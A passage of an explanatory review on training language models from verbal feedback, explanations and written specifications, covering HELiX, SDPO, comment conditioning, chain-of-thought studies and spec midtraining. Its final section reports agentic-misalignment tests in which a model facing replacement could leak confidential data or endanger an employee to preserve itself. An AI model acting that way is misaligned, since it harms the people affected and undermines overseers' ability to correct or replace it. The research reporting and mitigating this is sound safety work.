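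|---|---|---|---|
| that it is wrong | S^L | 100,000 | 99,999 |
| which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 | 45 |
| the correct version of that step | L | 5 | 5 |
| the full solution | constant | constant | 1 |

The second and third columns are orders of growth that omit constant factors, so the 50 doesn't mean that a learner needs 50 attempts. If the only reply is "wrong", the learner may have to try every combination. If it knows the first wrong step, it can keep the earlier steps and change only that one, failing at most nine times per step. Each correction permanently fixes at least one step, so five corrections are always enough.

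In the second kind of reply, which Xu and colleagues label "explanation", the teacher says which step is wrong but not why. A reason could also rule out other options with the same fault. If each reason ruled out at least half of the options still open for a step, including the one just tried, ten options would shrink to at most five, then two, then one. The learner would then fail at most three times per step and 15 times in all. Adding a reason to the error's location therefore prevents more failures when more of the other options share the fault.

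The benefit can be just as large when the teacher comments on every part of an answer at once. In another of their examples, the learner has to find a string of L zeros and ones, and the teacher marks each digit right or wrong. One comment then reveals the whole string, whereas a learner that receives only the reward must search among 2^L possible strings, more than a million for 20 digits.

Comments are not always better than rewards. If the comments are random text, the dimension is infinite, because no amount of random text gives information about the rewards. Xu and colleagues prove that learning from comments is no harder than learning from rewards if the feedback is discriminative, meaning that whenever two hypotheses assign different rewards to an action, the verifier can distinguish them, on average, from the comments on that action. Once the verifier's loss is rescaled, the dimension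 with comments is then at most the ordinary eluder dimension.

However, the dimension can greatly overstate the difficulty of learning. If the teacher's comments name the best action but reveal nothing about the rewards of the others, the dimension may be infinite even though the learner needs only one comment. Unlike the DFF dimension, it therefore gives no lower limit on what the best learner can achieve. Xu and colleagues leave open how to find a measure that does.

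### HELiX

The learning algorithm that Xu and colleagues propose is called HELiX, for "Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration". After each comment it does the following:

1. It keeps the hypotheses whose average loss so far is within a small tolerance of the lowest, and permanently discards the rest.
2. It checks whether one action is the best under every remaining hypothesis. If so, it takes that action.
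3. Otherwise, it finds the hypothesis that promises the highest reward for its best action, and tries that action.

The third step is optimistic. If the promised reward is real, the learner collects it, and if not, the comment may show that the hypothesis is wrong. The second step ends exploration once the remaining differences between hypotheses no longer affect what the learner should do. For example, a learner that doesn't know whether a reader dislikes long summaries or long sentences can stop investigating if the same summary would satisfy both complaints.

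Over T rounds, the regret of HELiX is at most of the order

$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{d}$$

where logarithmic factors in T are left out, d is the transfer eluder dimension, and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. The regret per round shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds. If the verifier's loss has a more convenient form, such as a squared error, the total grows like √T instead, and halving the bound per round takes only four times as many rounds.

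This guarantee concerns long runs. In the general proof, the tolerance after t comments is about √(2 ln(10Nt²/3δ)/t), where N is the number of hypotheses and δ is the accepted risk of discarding the true one. With only two hypotheses, 20 comments and a risk of 1 in 20, the tolerance is 1.04. No average loss can exceed 1, so the algorithm would not yet have discarded either hypothesis.

The version Xu and colleagues tested is therefore inspired by the proof but lacks its guarantee. The program asks a language model for three hypotheses that fit the comments so far, each with its best action. The model then scores every action under every hypothesis, giving a table of nine scores. If one action has the top score under all three hypotheses, the program takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest score anywhere in the table. No separate verifier checks the hypotheses, so the program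 relies on the language model to propose only ones that fit.

The scores also differ from the rewards in the theory. In the published prompt, they measure whether an action is aligned with a hypothesis, so an action usually scores close to 1 under the hypothesis that suggested it. This makes ties for the highest score likely, and the program breaks them by choosing whatever the model listed first. In this form, the optimistic step probably adds little to asking the model for its first idea.

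Xu and colleagues compared HELiX with a baseline in which the same model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, reasoned to one hypothesis and one action per turn. In Battleship, the model had 20 shots to sink three hidden ships on each of 20 maps. After each shot, the program reported a hit or a miss, the size of any ship hit, and the map so far. In Minesweeper, the model had 20 turns to uncover every safe cell. A hidden score measured progress, for example 0.5 points for hitting a ship without sinking it. HELiX earned more reward than the baseline in both games. It also earned more than a version without the consensus check, which suggests that the check helps.

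HELiX used about four times as many tokens (units of text) as the baseline in Battleship and 3.7 times as many in Minesweeper. Xu and colleagues did not let the baseline use the same number of tokens, for instance by generating several answers and choosing the most common, so some of the advantage may come from the extra computation. The feedback in these games also needs almost no interpretation, because a report of a hit or a miss has only one meaning, unlike a complaint about a character's motivation.

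### When the verifier misreads the teacher

Suppose a user writes "this is a bit much" about the emails an assistant drafts, and means that the tone is too effusive. The verifier takes the comment to be about length. The learner has two hypotheses, that the user wants a plainer tone or shorter emails. If the verifier judges the tone hypothesis inconsistent with 40% of the user's comments and the length hypothesis inconsistent with 30%, the true hypothesis has the higher average loss, and the third assumption is false.

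At first HELiX keeps both hypotheses, because the difference of 0.1 is within its tolerance. But the tolerance shrinks as comments accumulate, so with enough feedback of the same kind HELiX discards the true hypothesis and can't recover it. Random misreadings are much less harmful, because they affect both hypotheses and the difference between them becomes clearer with time.

Xu and colleagues relax the assumption by allowing the true hypothesis to have an average loss up to Δ above the lowest possible. This adds a term of order √Δ per round to the regret bound. Reducing the verifier's error to a quarter therefore halves this term, but more feedback does not remove it. Similarly, if the learner's reward mapping is wrong by up to δ under any hypothesis, the bound grows by order δ per round.

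These results show that a slightly biased verifier does limited damage, but a designer can't calculate the damage without knowing Δ. Measuring Δ requires knowing what the teacher meant and comparing it with the verifier's judgements. Xu and colleagues did a related check by hand on ten games of Battleship and found that the model's proposed hypotheses included the true one at about 96% of the steps. This supports their use of the model in Battleship, where the feedback is nearly unambiguous, but it is weak evidence about how often a language model would misread a person's criticism.

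The verifier also limits which distinctions the learner can make. In the framework, two hypotheses count as the same if the verifier gives them the same loss for every possible action and comment. This is useful for paraphrases such as "prefers short emails" and "dislikes long emails", which the learner shouldn't treat as different hypotheses. But if the verifier treats "too effusive" and "too long" as the same complaint, the learner can't tell them apart either, however carefully the teacher words the next comment.

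### Turning criticism into new weights

HELiX doesn't change the language model's parameters, or weights. What it learns exists only in the text of the current task and is lost when the next task begins. To make that learning last, developers have to change the weights. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, orders the methods by how much of the criticism they keep, from the full text down to a single number.

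Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a scalar reward, a single number that scores each answer. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a scalar reward loses the detail of a reviewer's criticism. A reviewer might call one answer redundant but correct and another compact but full of typos, and both could receive 0.8.

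The simplest way to use the text is to have the model read the criticism and write a better answer, and then to fine-tune it on that answer without the criticism. The criticism then affects training only through the answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) includes this method as a baseline on 131 competitive programming problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training. Fine-tuning on the successful answers it wrote after reading feedback raised this to 42.7%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. However, it also lowered the average score on four unrelated tests from 43.5 to 41.4, compared with 41.8 for GRPO.

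### Conditioning on the comment

Luo and colleagues reverse the usual order of answer and comment. They show the model the comment first, then the question, and train it to produce the answer that received this comment. By Bayes' rule, a model that learns this perfectly will write answers with probability

$$P(y \mid x, c) \propto P_0(y \mid x)\,P(c \mid x, y)$$

where x is the question, y the answer, c the comment, and P₀ the model before training. A user can then put a favourable comment in front of a new question to get an answer that would deserve it. Suppose a model answers correctly 20% of the time, and a reviewer writes "correct and clear" about 90% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Conditioned on that comment, the model should be correct with probability 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

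This training uses bad answers as well as good ones, because a bad answer is an example of what earns a bad comment. In a second stage, the model writes answers conditioned on favourable comments, receives new comments on them, and trains on the results. It can then learn from answers that were meant to earn praise but didn't.

In the experiments, a small language model, GPT-5-nano, wrote all the comments and also gave the scores that GRPO used. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy averaged over five mathematics tests was as follows:

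| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 27.0 |
| fine-tuning on correct answers only | 30.4 |
| conditioning on comments, first stage | 28.8 |
| GRPO with scores | 38.4 |
| conditioning on comments, both stages | 38.7 |
| learning to write the comments | 9.1 |

The text brought no clear gain in accuracy over the scores, since its lead was only 0.3 points. The method also still relied on scores and correctness checks. Luo and colleagues used the scores to decide which comments counted as favourable, and they selected first-stage questions that had both right and wrong answers. Learning to write comments worked poorly, which fits the earlier finding that explanations often fail to help as targets, though Luo and colleagues note that this approach can work well with more detailed criticism.

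Conditioning gives the user more control. On one of the tests, the model was 68.5% accurate after a wholly favourable comment and 17.1% after a wholly unfavourable one. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of the answers contained code, compared with 22.7% after the favourable comment. An ordinary instruction-tuned model from the same family showed no such differences. The quality of the comments mattered only moderately. In a separate comparison, precise comments in the style of a professional reviewer led to an accuracy of 35.3%, and vague ones in the style of an ordinary user to 32.8%.

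Praise for brevity made training unstable. When favourable comments called answers concise, the model wrote shorter answers, which received more such comments, and training on those comments shortened its answers further. Removing comments about length solved the problem. "Concise" presumably meant that an answer contained nothing unnecessary, but the training connected the word only with short answers.

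### Distilling the reader into the writer

Hübotter and colleagues use criticism to find the parts of an answer that need to change. Their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), gives one model two roles. The student answers a question without help. The self-teacher is the same model with the feedback added to its prompt. It doesn't write a new answer but goes through the student's answer and calculates how probable each token would have been, given the feedback. Training then moves the student towards these probabilities by reducing

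$$\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

where π is the model, y_{<t} is the answer up to position t, and KL is again a measure of distance. Training holds the second distribution fixed, because otherwise the self-teacher could reduce the difference by ignoring the feedback.

In the paper's example, the question asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, the student's code includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The self-teacher's probabilities then stay close to the student's at most tokens but differ at the few tokens that set the end of the range. If the student gave one of those tokens a probability of 0.8 and the self-teacher gives it 0.2, its signal is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. GRPO would give every token in the failed answer the same negative signal, including the correct ones.

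On the programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. To find out how much of the gain came from the token-level signal, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the signal over each whole answer. This reduced the gain, but SDPO still outperformed GRPO, so the information in the feedback seems to help even when it isn't assigned to particular tokens. Training and testing appear to have used the same problems, with half of the final checks available during training, so the scores may be weak evidence of performance on new problems.

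The feedback consisted of messages from the programming environment, such as a division by zero in line 73, and correct solutions that the model had found in other attempts. A shorter run tested them separately:

| Text shown to the self-teacher | Its accuracy before training (%) | Accuracy of the trained student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| messages from the environment | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| a correct solution | 42.4 | 42.6 |
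| both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| both, and the failed attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

Messages alone helped less than solutions alone, but the two together helped clearly more than either alone. Showing the self-teacher the failed attempt as well made results worse. It then reproduced the same environment output 30% of the time, compared with 10% otherwise.

SDPO can work without any criticism. On science questions and tool use, the only extra text was a correct solution from another attempt, which is closer to a demonstration than to an explanation. On these tasks, SDPO averaged 70.2% on questions held back from training, against 66.6% for GRPO. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) and *DemoPSD* (2026), which build on SDPO, also list correct solutions or verified reasoning as examples of the extra text. *MulFeRL* (2026) stays closer to criticism and has the model generate a new answer guided by the feedback,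 instead of only rescoring the old one.

SDPO depends on the model's ability to understand the feedback. Its advantage over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with model size. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it did worse than GRPO. A weak model misjudges which tokens caused the error, and training then builds these misjudgements into its weights. A biased verifier causes the same problem, but here the mistakes are harder to find because no hypothesis is written down.

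### Training a model to use criticism

A developer can train a model to respond better to comments in general, instead of storing the lesson of each comment in the weights. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) turned mathematics problems into conversations between two language models, a student and a teacher. The teacher could see the correct answer and gave guidance, and the conversation ended when the student solved the problem or ran out of turns. The student received a reward of 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise. The comments are therefore part of the student's input, and the training signal is still a scalar.

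The student, Gemma-3-12B, trained on 2,000 competition problems with at most four turns each. On 500 new problems, it kept improving for up to ten turns. A model trained to answer in a single turn did about as well on its first attempt but fell further behind as the conversation went on, even when its training used four times as many attempts per problem. Training on a fixed set of successful conversations helped less than reinforcement learning. Using a stronger teacher during training made little difference, though using one at test time helped the student.

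The skill transferred to other subjects and other kinds of comment. Training on mathematics improved the student's use of feedback about failed tests in programming, and training on programming helped with mathematics. Cook and colleagues also tested the student on problems that a simulated user reveals piece by piece, without correcting anything. Accuracy on mathematics problems of this kind rose from 62.7% to 69.9%, compared with 63.7% after single-turn reinforcement learning. When the same problems were stated in full, the two kinds of training performed about equally well (94.1% and 94.4%).

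A student can resolve some ambiguities by asking what the teacher means, but this training rarely produced questions on its own. Cook and colleagues therefore began with conversations in which they replaced some of the student's wrong answers with useful questions. After reinforcement learning, this student was more than five times as likely as the original model to ask for clarification on the problems revealed piece by piece, and it made far fewer premature attempts.

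The teachers in these conversations knew the answer or the test results, so the student had little opportunity to learn when to reject criticism. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow even incorrect ones. A person who comments on an assistant's work doesn't always know the answer, and a student trained only with well-informed teachers may change a correct answer because somebody objected to it.

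## Experiments on whether learners use the content of explanations

A learner that improves after training with explanations has not necessarily used their content. Explanations can change the results in three ways, and each needs its own control:

- They can speed up learning, so that the learner reaches the same rule with fewer labels. To measure this, the experimenter gives two groups the same labelled examples, adds explanations for one group only, and compares the groups at several training sizes.
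- They can lead the learner to a different rule that fits the same labels. Both groups may then do equally well on ordinary test examples, so the test has to include cases where features that always occurred together in training point to different answers.
- They can help merely as extra text. For instance, having to predict additional words may keep a network from fitting the training examples too closely. The control is to shuffle the explanations, so that each one accompanies the wrong example, or to replace them with false ones.

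Experiments that compare correct explanations with shuffled ones also need a group without explanations, because shuffled explanations can hurt performance. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled their marks, BERT did worse than with no marks, so a comparison with shuffled marks alone would have overstated the benefit of the correct ones.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

An explanation can also raise a learner's score by revealing the label, a problem known as label leakage. In one pair from e-SNLI, the first sentence is about a baby who wants to play with a guitar, and the second is "A blonde baby." The label is "neutral" because the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. The annotator's explanation is "Not all babies are blonde." A program that had seen enough of these explanations could guess "neutral" from the words "not all", without reading either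 sentence. Hase and Bansal note that the form of an e-SNLI explanation makes its label easy to infer.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on its own, and a person's explanations give away the label in half of the test cases. If the model reads the explanations during the test, its score rises to 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%, even if it learns nothing from the other half. An experimenter can check whether explanations give away labels by training a second model to predict the labels from the explanations alone, or avoid the problem by withholding explanations of the test cases.

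Leakage during training can instead make a model look worse than it could be. Hase and Bansal describe a method by Zhou and colleagues (2020) that let a model read an example's own explanation while it learned to predict that example's label. At test time, the model had only explanations of other examples. A model trained this way may learn to rely on clues to the label that are missing at test time. Hase and Bansal therefore never gave their model an example's own explanation, even in training.

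### A task that is hard without explanations

To find out when explanations help, Hase and Bansal designed an artificial task in which they controlled what each explanation conveyed. The input is a sequence of 20 numbers. The first number, called the index, determines four other numbers, m, n, r and d. If the second number is 1, the label is 1 when the sequence contains more m's than n's. If the second number is 2, the label is 1 when the sequence contains more r's than d's. The explanation lists the index and the four numbers it determines.

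In their example, the sequence starts with 962 and 1, and the explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). The learner therefore has to compare the number of 80s with the number of 40s and can ignore the 17s and 27s. The sequence contains two 80s and one 40, so the label is 1.

The training set had 5,000 sequences with 500 different indexes, so ten sequences shared each explanation. The learner was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. For each new sequence, a second network retrieved explanations from the training set that seemed relevant. The prediction was an average over the retrieved explanations, weighted by the second network's relevance scores.

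Accuracy was above 98% with retrieved explanations and 62.2% without them. Even 50,000 training sequences raised accuracy without explanations only to 87.11%. The explanations mainly sped up learning. In principle, a model could learn the task from the labels alone by memorising which four numbers go with each index, because those numbers appear in all ten sequences with that index. When the data contained only a few different indexes, RoBERTa did as well without explanations as with them.

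The gain depended on the explanations being relevant, not just on the extra text. When Hase and Bansal removed the index from the sequences, the retrieval network could no longer select the relevant explanations, and accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. The model still received explanations of the right form, so this is a rough version of the shuffled control.

They also tested which rule the model learned by varying how often the two pairs of numbers gave the same answer in training. In the test, the pairs agreed only half the time regardless of the training rate, so a model had to compare the correct pair to do well. They tried a shorter explanation too, which named only the correct pair and should be easier to use. In every condition, the model received the explanation for the right index.

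| Numbers in the explanation | Agreement between the pairs in training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| all four | half the time | above 99% |
| all four | always | about 75% |
| the correct pair only | half the time | about 75% |
| the correct pair only | always | about 75% |

A model can score 75% without knowing which pair matters by answering 1 whenever either comparison favours 1. It is right whenever the two comparisons agree, which is half of the test, and in half of the remaining cases.

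A person would take the shorter explanation to mean "count these two numbers", but the model just received two more numbers at the end of a list, with nothing to indicate that they had a special role. Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as people would. If the two pairs always agree in training, the labels also fit every interpretation of the explanation equally well, so the model can't learn from them which pair the explanation indicates. An explanation can settle which of two rules is correct only if the learner has some other way to find out what the explanation means.

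### Real datasets and two versions of the paper

The same retrieval method brought no statistically significant gain on the real datasets e-SNLI, SemEval and TACRED. The task in SemEval and TACRED is to identify the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence, such as that one person is the other's spouse. The table gives the results with all the training data.

| Dataset | Training examples | Explanations | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | Difference, with 95% interval |
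|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 549,367 | 91.06 | 91.41 | 0.35 ± 0.79 |
| SemEval | 7,016 | 203 | 76.94 | 76.91 | −0.03 ± 2.24 |
| TACRED | 68,124 | 169 | 88.29 | 88.59 | 0.30 ± 0.71 |

These intervals are compatible with a gain of about one point on e-SNLI and TACRED and about two on SemEval, so the experiment rules out large benefits but not small ones. Only 2.9% of the SemEval training examples and 0.25% of the TACRED ones had explanations, which makes the lack of a benefit on those datasets less surprising. Scarcity can't explain the e-SNLI result, because every training example there had an explanation. More labels clearly helped, since doubling the TACRED training set from 5,000 to 10,000 examples raised accuracy without explanations by 1.28 points.

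Hase and Bansal propose six conditions for this method to work:

1. The model can infer something relevant from the input and the explanation together that it can't infer as well from the input alone.
2. An easily computed feature, like the index, links new inputs to old explanations.
3. Explanations of some examples are relevant to others.
4. The model knows, or can find out, how to interpret the explanations.
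5. The classifier is already fairly good before the retrieval network starts to learn.
6. The retrieval network is already fairly good before the classifier starts to learn.

The last two conditions reflect how the networks depend on each other. The retrieval network learns which explanations are useful from the classifier's predictions, and the classifier can learn only from what the retrieval network finds. Training both networks from the start failed. The retrieval network also could not learn to retrieve when it started as an ordinary RoBERTa instead of a version already trained to compare sentence meanings.

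Hase and Bansal suggest that at least one condition fails for each real dataset, but they don't identify which. For e-SNLI, the first seems likely to fail. A language model probably already stores the fact that not all babies are blonde, so the explanation adds little. Hase and Bansal expect more explanations to add little as models store more knowledge, but they expect others to become more useful as models get better at reading instructions and explanations.

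These negative results appear only in the 2021 preprint. The version that Hase and Bansal published in May 2022 keeps the artificial task and its 37-point gain, but leaves out the three real datasets, the test with the two pairs of numbers and the six conditions. In an appendix, they note that the longer report studied whether retrieval helps on existing datasets, but they don't give the answer. They do mention that other researchers had failed to get improvements from thousands of explanations. Readers of only this version would see retrieval succeed on a task designed for it, but would not learn that the same method had brought no clear gain elsewhere.

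### Agents that predict explanations

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that an explanation can change which rule a learner adopts. The researchers trained agents, programs that choose actions and learn from rewards, to find the odd one out among four objects in a simulated room. The agents saw only images and earned a reward for touching the right object.

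During training, a program supplied two kinds of sentence. One kind described an object when the agent was next to it, for instance as a horizontally striped red triangle in the corner. The other gave the reason for the result after the agent chose, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The agent's network had an extra output to predict these sentences and didn't receive them as input. Training adjusted the whole network to make the predictions more accurate. The agent didn't need explanations in the test, so they couldn't reveal the answer.

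In the experiment on competing rules, the right object in every training room had a unique colour, a unique shape and a unique texture, so an agent could earn every reward by attending to any one of the three. Four groups of agents trained on the same task with the same rewards. One group received no explanations, and the other three received explanations that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, and the fourth had no unique property.

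| Feature | Agents without explanations that chose by it (%) | Agents with explanations of it that chose by it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| colour | 55.4 ± 2.6 | 95.5 ± 0.9 |
| shape | 24.2 ± 7.6 | 87.5 ± 2.9 |
| texture | 15.4 ± 6.7 | 86.2 ± 0.9 |

The figures are averages and standard deviations over three training runs with different random seeds. Three runs is a small number, but even the smallest difference, 40 points for colour, is much larger than the variation between runs.

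Extra text can't account for this result, because the three groups with explanations received the same amount of text in the same form and still learned different rules. This makes the comparison stronger than one with shuffled explanations. Lampinen and colleagues ran a shuffled control on their other tasks, and the shuffled explanations didn't help at all. In the basic task, sentences that were true of objects in the room but unrelated to what the agent was doing still helped, though learning was much slower.

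The agents' success seems to conflict with Hase and Bansal's finding that explanations fail when two features always agree in training. The results probably differ because the agents could learn the words separately from the reward. Although the right object was always unique in color, shape and texture, red objects came in many shapes and textures during training, so the agents could learn from the images what "red" refers to. RoBERTa could learn what its explanations meant only from the labels, which fitted both pairs of numbers equally well.

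However, the experiment doesn't show that the agents understood "because". To predict the word "triangle", a network must recognise triangles, and an agent may then choose by shape because shape has become easier to detect. Both kinds of sentence mentioned the same feature, so plain descriptions might have been enough. The basic task provides some evidence against this. Agents that spent half their episodes learning to find an object with a named property, such as a red one, became no better at finding the odd one out. But only four runs tested this, two for each of two versions of the training, and none involved the competing rules.

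In a harder task, reasons helped the agent learn more than descriptions did. The agent had three trials in which it could use a magic wand to change one object's colour, shape or texture, and then a final trial for ten times the reward. Only one of these features mattered in each episode, and the agent had to find out which by experimenting. Agents that predicted explanations succeeded in 96.9% of the easier episodes and 90.5% of the harder ones, compared with about 24% for agents without explanations. In the harder episodes, agents trained only on descriptions learned nothing, while those trained only on reasons made some progress.

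Explanations were less useful when the task was easy. When only position or colour ever determined the odd one out, agents without explanations learned just as quickly as agents with them. When any of four features could determine it, agents without explanations learned position and part of colour but largely ignored shape and texture, and they reached 61.9%, compared with 91.3% for agents with explanations.

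Lampinen and colleagues also tried giving the sentences to the agent as input. This did not help, and it reduced the benefit of predicting them when the agent did both, presumably because the agent could copy a sentence it had just read. An agent can also ignore an input, but not a prediction it is trained to get right. Hase and Bansal had instead concluded that, for language models, explanations are more promising as inputs than as targets. The learners were very different, since Lampinen's agents started with no knowledge of language, while a pretrained model already represents most words it would have to predict. Neither result supports a general rule about whether explanations work better as inputs or as targets.

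These agents needed many repetitions of similar sentences, which a program could easily supply. Lampinen and colleagues point out that people can learn from a single explanation because they already know the language.

### Invalid reasoning in prompts

Language models can also use explanations in a prompt, without any change to their weights. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains a few example questions, each with its answer and the reasoning that leads to it, followed by a new question. The model then usually writes out its own reasoning before it answers. If the model learns how to reason from the examples, mistakes in them should make it reason badly.

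*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested whether learners use the content of explanations by rewriting the reasoning but keeping the correct answers. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid reasoning adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version calculates that the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

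The experiments ran the prompts on a version of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of that time. They tested it on 800 arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 125 questions from Bamboogle that require combining facts. The Bamboogle answers were scored by how closely they matched the correct ones.

| Worked examples in the prompt | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| answers without reasoning | 15.4 | 20.6 |
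| valid reasoning | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| reasoning in a jumbled order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| reasoning unrelated to the question | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Wang and colleagues report that prompts with invalid reasoning preserve 80 to 90% of the performance achieved with valid reasoning, but this figure includes what the model could do without any reasoning in the prompt. On GSM8K, valid reasoning improved accuracy by 33.1 points over prompts with answers alone, and invalid reasoning improved it by 24.1 points, or 73% as much. On Bamboogle, the figure was 76%. Validity therefore accounted for about a quarter of the benefit. The model solved 196 GSM8K problems with only one of the two prompts, including 62 that it solved only with the invalid one.

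Unrelated reasoning was worse than no reasoning on GSM8K, so not just any extra text helps. The reasoning had to be about the question and in a sensible order, but it mattered much less whether the steps were correct. When the model got the right answer after reading invalid examples, its own reasoning was almost always valid. It hadn't learned the examples' errors, such as subtracting one sister's chocolates from the other's. Wang and colleagues infer that the model had acquired most of its ability to reason before it saw the prompt, and that the examples mainly showed it what form the answer should take.

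Critics objected that such studies used too few tasks and that the tasks were too easy. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) therefore repeated the test on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier language models had scored below the average person. One of its invalid examples claimed that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, today is 11/12/2018. On average, the model scored highest with valid reasoning, slightly lower with invalid reasoning, and lowest with answers alone. But the results varied greatly from task to task, and the researchers could afford to test only one model, Codex.

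They also found mistakes in the reasoning that earlier researchers had written for three of the tasks and believed to be valid. One example multiplied −61 by −3 and got 123, which is the product of −41 and −3. The earlier researchers confirmed the errors. Prompts with such mistakes had still helped models, and nobody had noticed the problem from the scores.

One experiment from 2024 gave a similar result, and another gave some evidence for the opposite. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) had GPT-4 decode shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places away in the alphabet. GPT-4's accuracy stayed about the same when the worked example contained many errors. *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested prompts that included both a correct and an incorrect line of reasoning. Adding the incorrect line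 did not reliably help unless the prompt also explained the mistake. On questions about dates, for example, accuracy was 82.2% with the unexplained mistake and 82.27% without it. The explanations may have helped because of their content, but they also made the prompt longer. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with irrelevant explanations of the same length.

All these models are several generations old, so the figures don't show how much validity matters in a prompt today. The explanations also had little to add to these tasks, because the rules of arithmetic are the same in every problem and a model that already knows them doesn't need them explained. The results are therefore weak evidence about explanations of a rule the model doesn't know, such as an employer's refund policy.

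### Designs that can identify a reading

Of these designs, the one with three sets of explanations for the same rewards gives the best evidence that a learner uses content. If two groups receive the same examples and labels but different explanations, and then disagree on new cases as the explanations would lead one to expect, neither the labels nor the amount of text can account for the difference. Researchers have since used this design with language models, in an experiment on preferences about cheese. The design also works after a learner has finished training. Luo and colleagues, for instance, put different comments before the same test questions, and their model's answers changed to match the comments.

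A false but coherent explanation makes a good comparison, because a learner that uses it should make predictable mistakes. Measuring accuracy alone isn't enough to identify those mistakes. Wang and colleagues had to read their model's output to tell that it had not adopted the invalid reasoning.

However, a learner can respond to the content of an explanation and still choose the wrong reading. Take "correct because it is uniquely red", in a room where the chosen object is also unique in shape and texture. Three rules that reward this object are that colour alone decides, that all three features are necessary, and that any one of them is enough. Sufficiency is compatible with the first and third rules. But-for necessity is compatible with the first and second, because under the third the object would still be correct in another colour. To find out which rule the agent has learned, an experimenter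 could show it rooms in which only one object stands out, and let it decline to choose:

| The object is unique in | Colour alone decides | All three are necessary | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour only | choose | decline | choose |
| shape only | decline | decline | choose |

Lampinen's test distinguished between colour, shape and texture, but it could not separate every rule an agent might have learned. An agent that had learned that all three features were necessary would have found no correct object in the test room. Because guessing carried no penalty, it might have picked the object with the unique colour anyway, and the experimenters would have counted this as following the explanation. With a small penalty for wrong choices, such an agent would do better to decline to choose.

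## Training language models on the reasons for intended behaviour

A developer can show a language model how to behave in some situations but not in all of them. Some developers therefore write a specification, a document that describes the intended behaviour in general and often gives reasons for it. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. The standard training method is to fine-tune the model on conversations that follow the specification. Like labelled photographs, these conversations fit more than one rule, because many motives would lead to the same replies.

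### Model spec midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, try to settle the motive before the model sees any of these conversations. Their method has four steps:

1. Start with a base model, which has learned to predict ordinary text but not to act as an assistant.
2. Generate a large and varied set of documents that discuss the specification, including the reasons for the behaviour it asks for.
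3. Continue training the base model on these documents, in the same way as on ordinary text. This step is the midtraining.
4. Fine-tune the model on conversations in which an assistant follows the specification.

In Hase and Bansal's scheme, the documents serve as a prior because they change which rules the model favours before it learns from the conversations.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the effect with preferences about cheese. They wrote two specifications with the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by affordability and the other by support for America. They trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed these preferences. The conversations were consistent with either explanation, or with no reason beyond the cheeses themselves.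 On other subjects, the first model consistently preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

The conversations were identical, so the documents must account for the difference, just as the explanations did for Lampinen's agents. Models trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations also showed the values more strongly than models trained on the documents alone. Conversations about cheese had apparently strengthened a preference for affordable art, which suggests that the models had learned the connection the documents made between the two, rather than only the value itself.

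### Harmful actions by agents

A more practical test concerned agentic misalignment, in which a model using tools acts unethically to preserve itself or protect its goals. In these scenarios, the model handles a company's email and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee.

The specification for this test explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning conversation consisted of one question and one answer, and was very different from the email scenarios.

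Li and colleagues compared their method with a baseline based on deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024. Deliberative alignment trains a model on answers that come with written reasoning about the specification. The baseline used only the supervised part of that method and no documents. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model took a harmful action.

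| Model | Before this training | Deliberative alignment baseline | Documents, then conversations |
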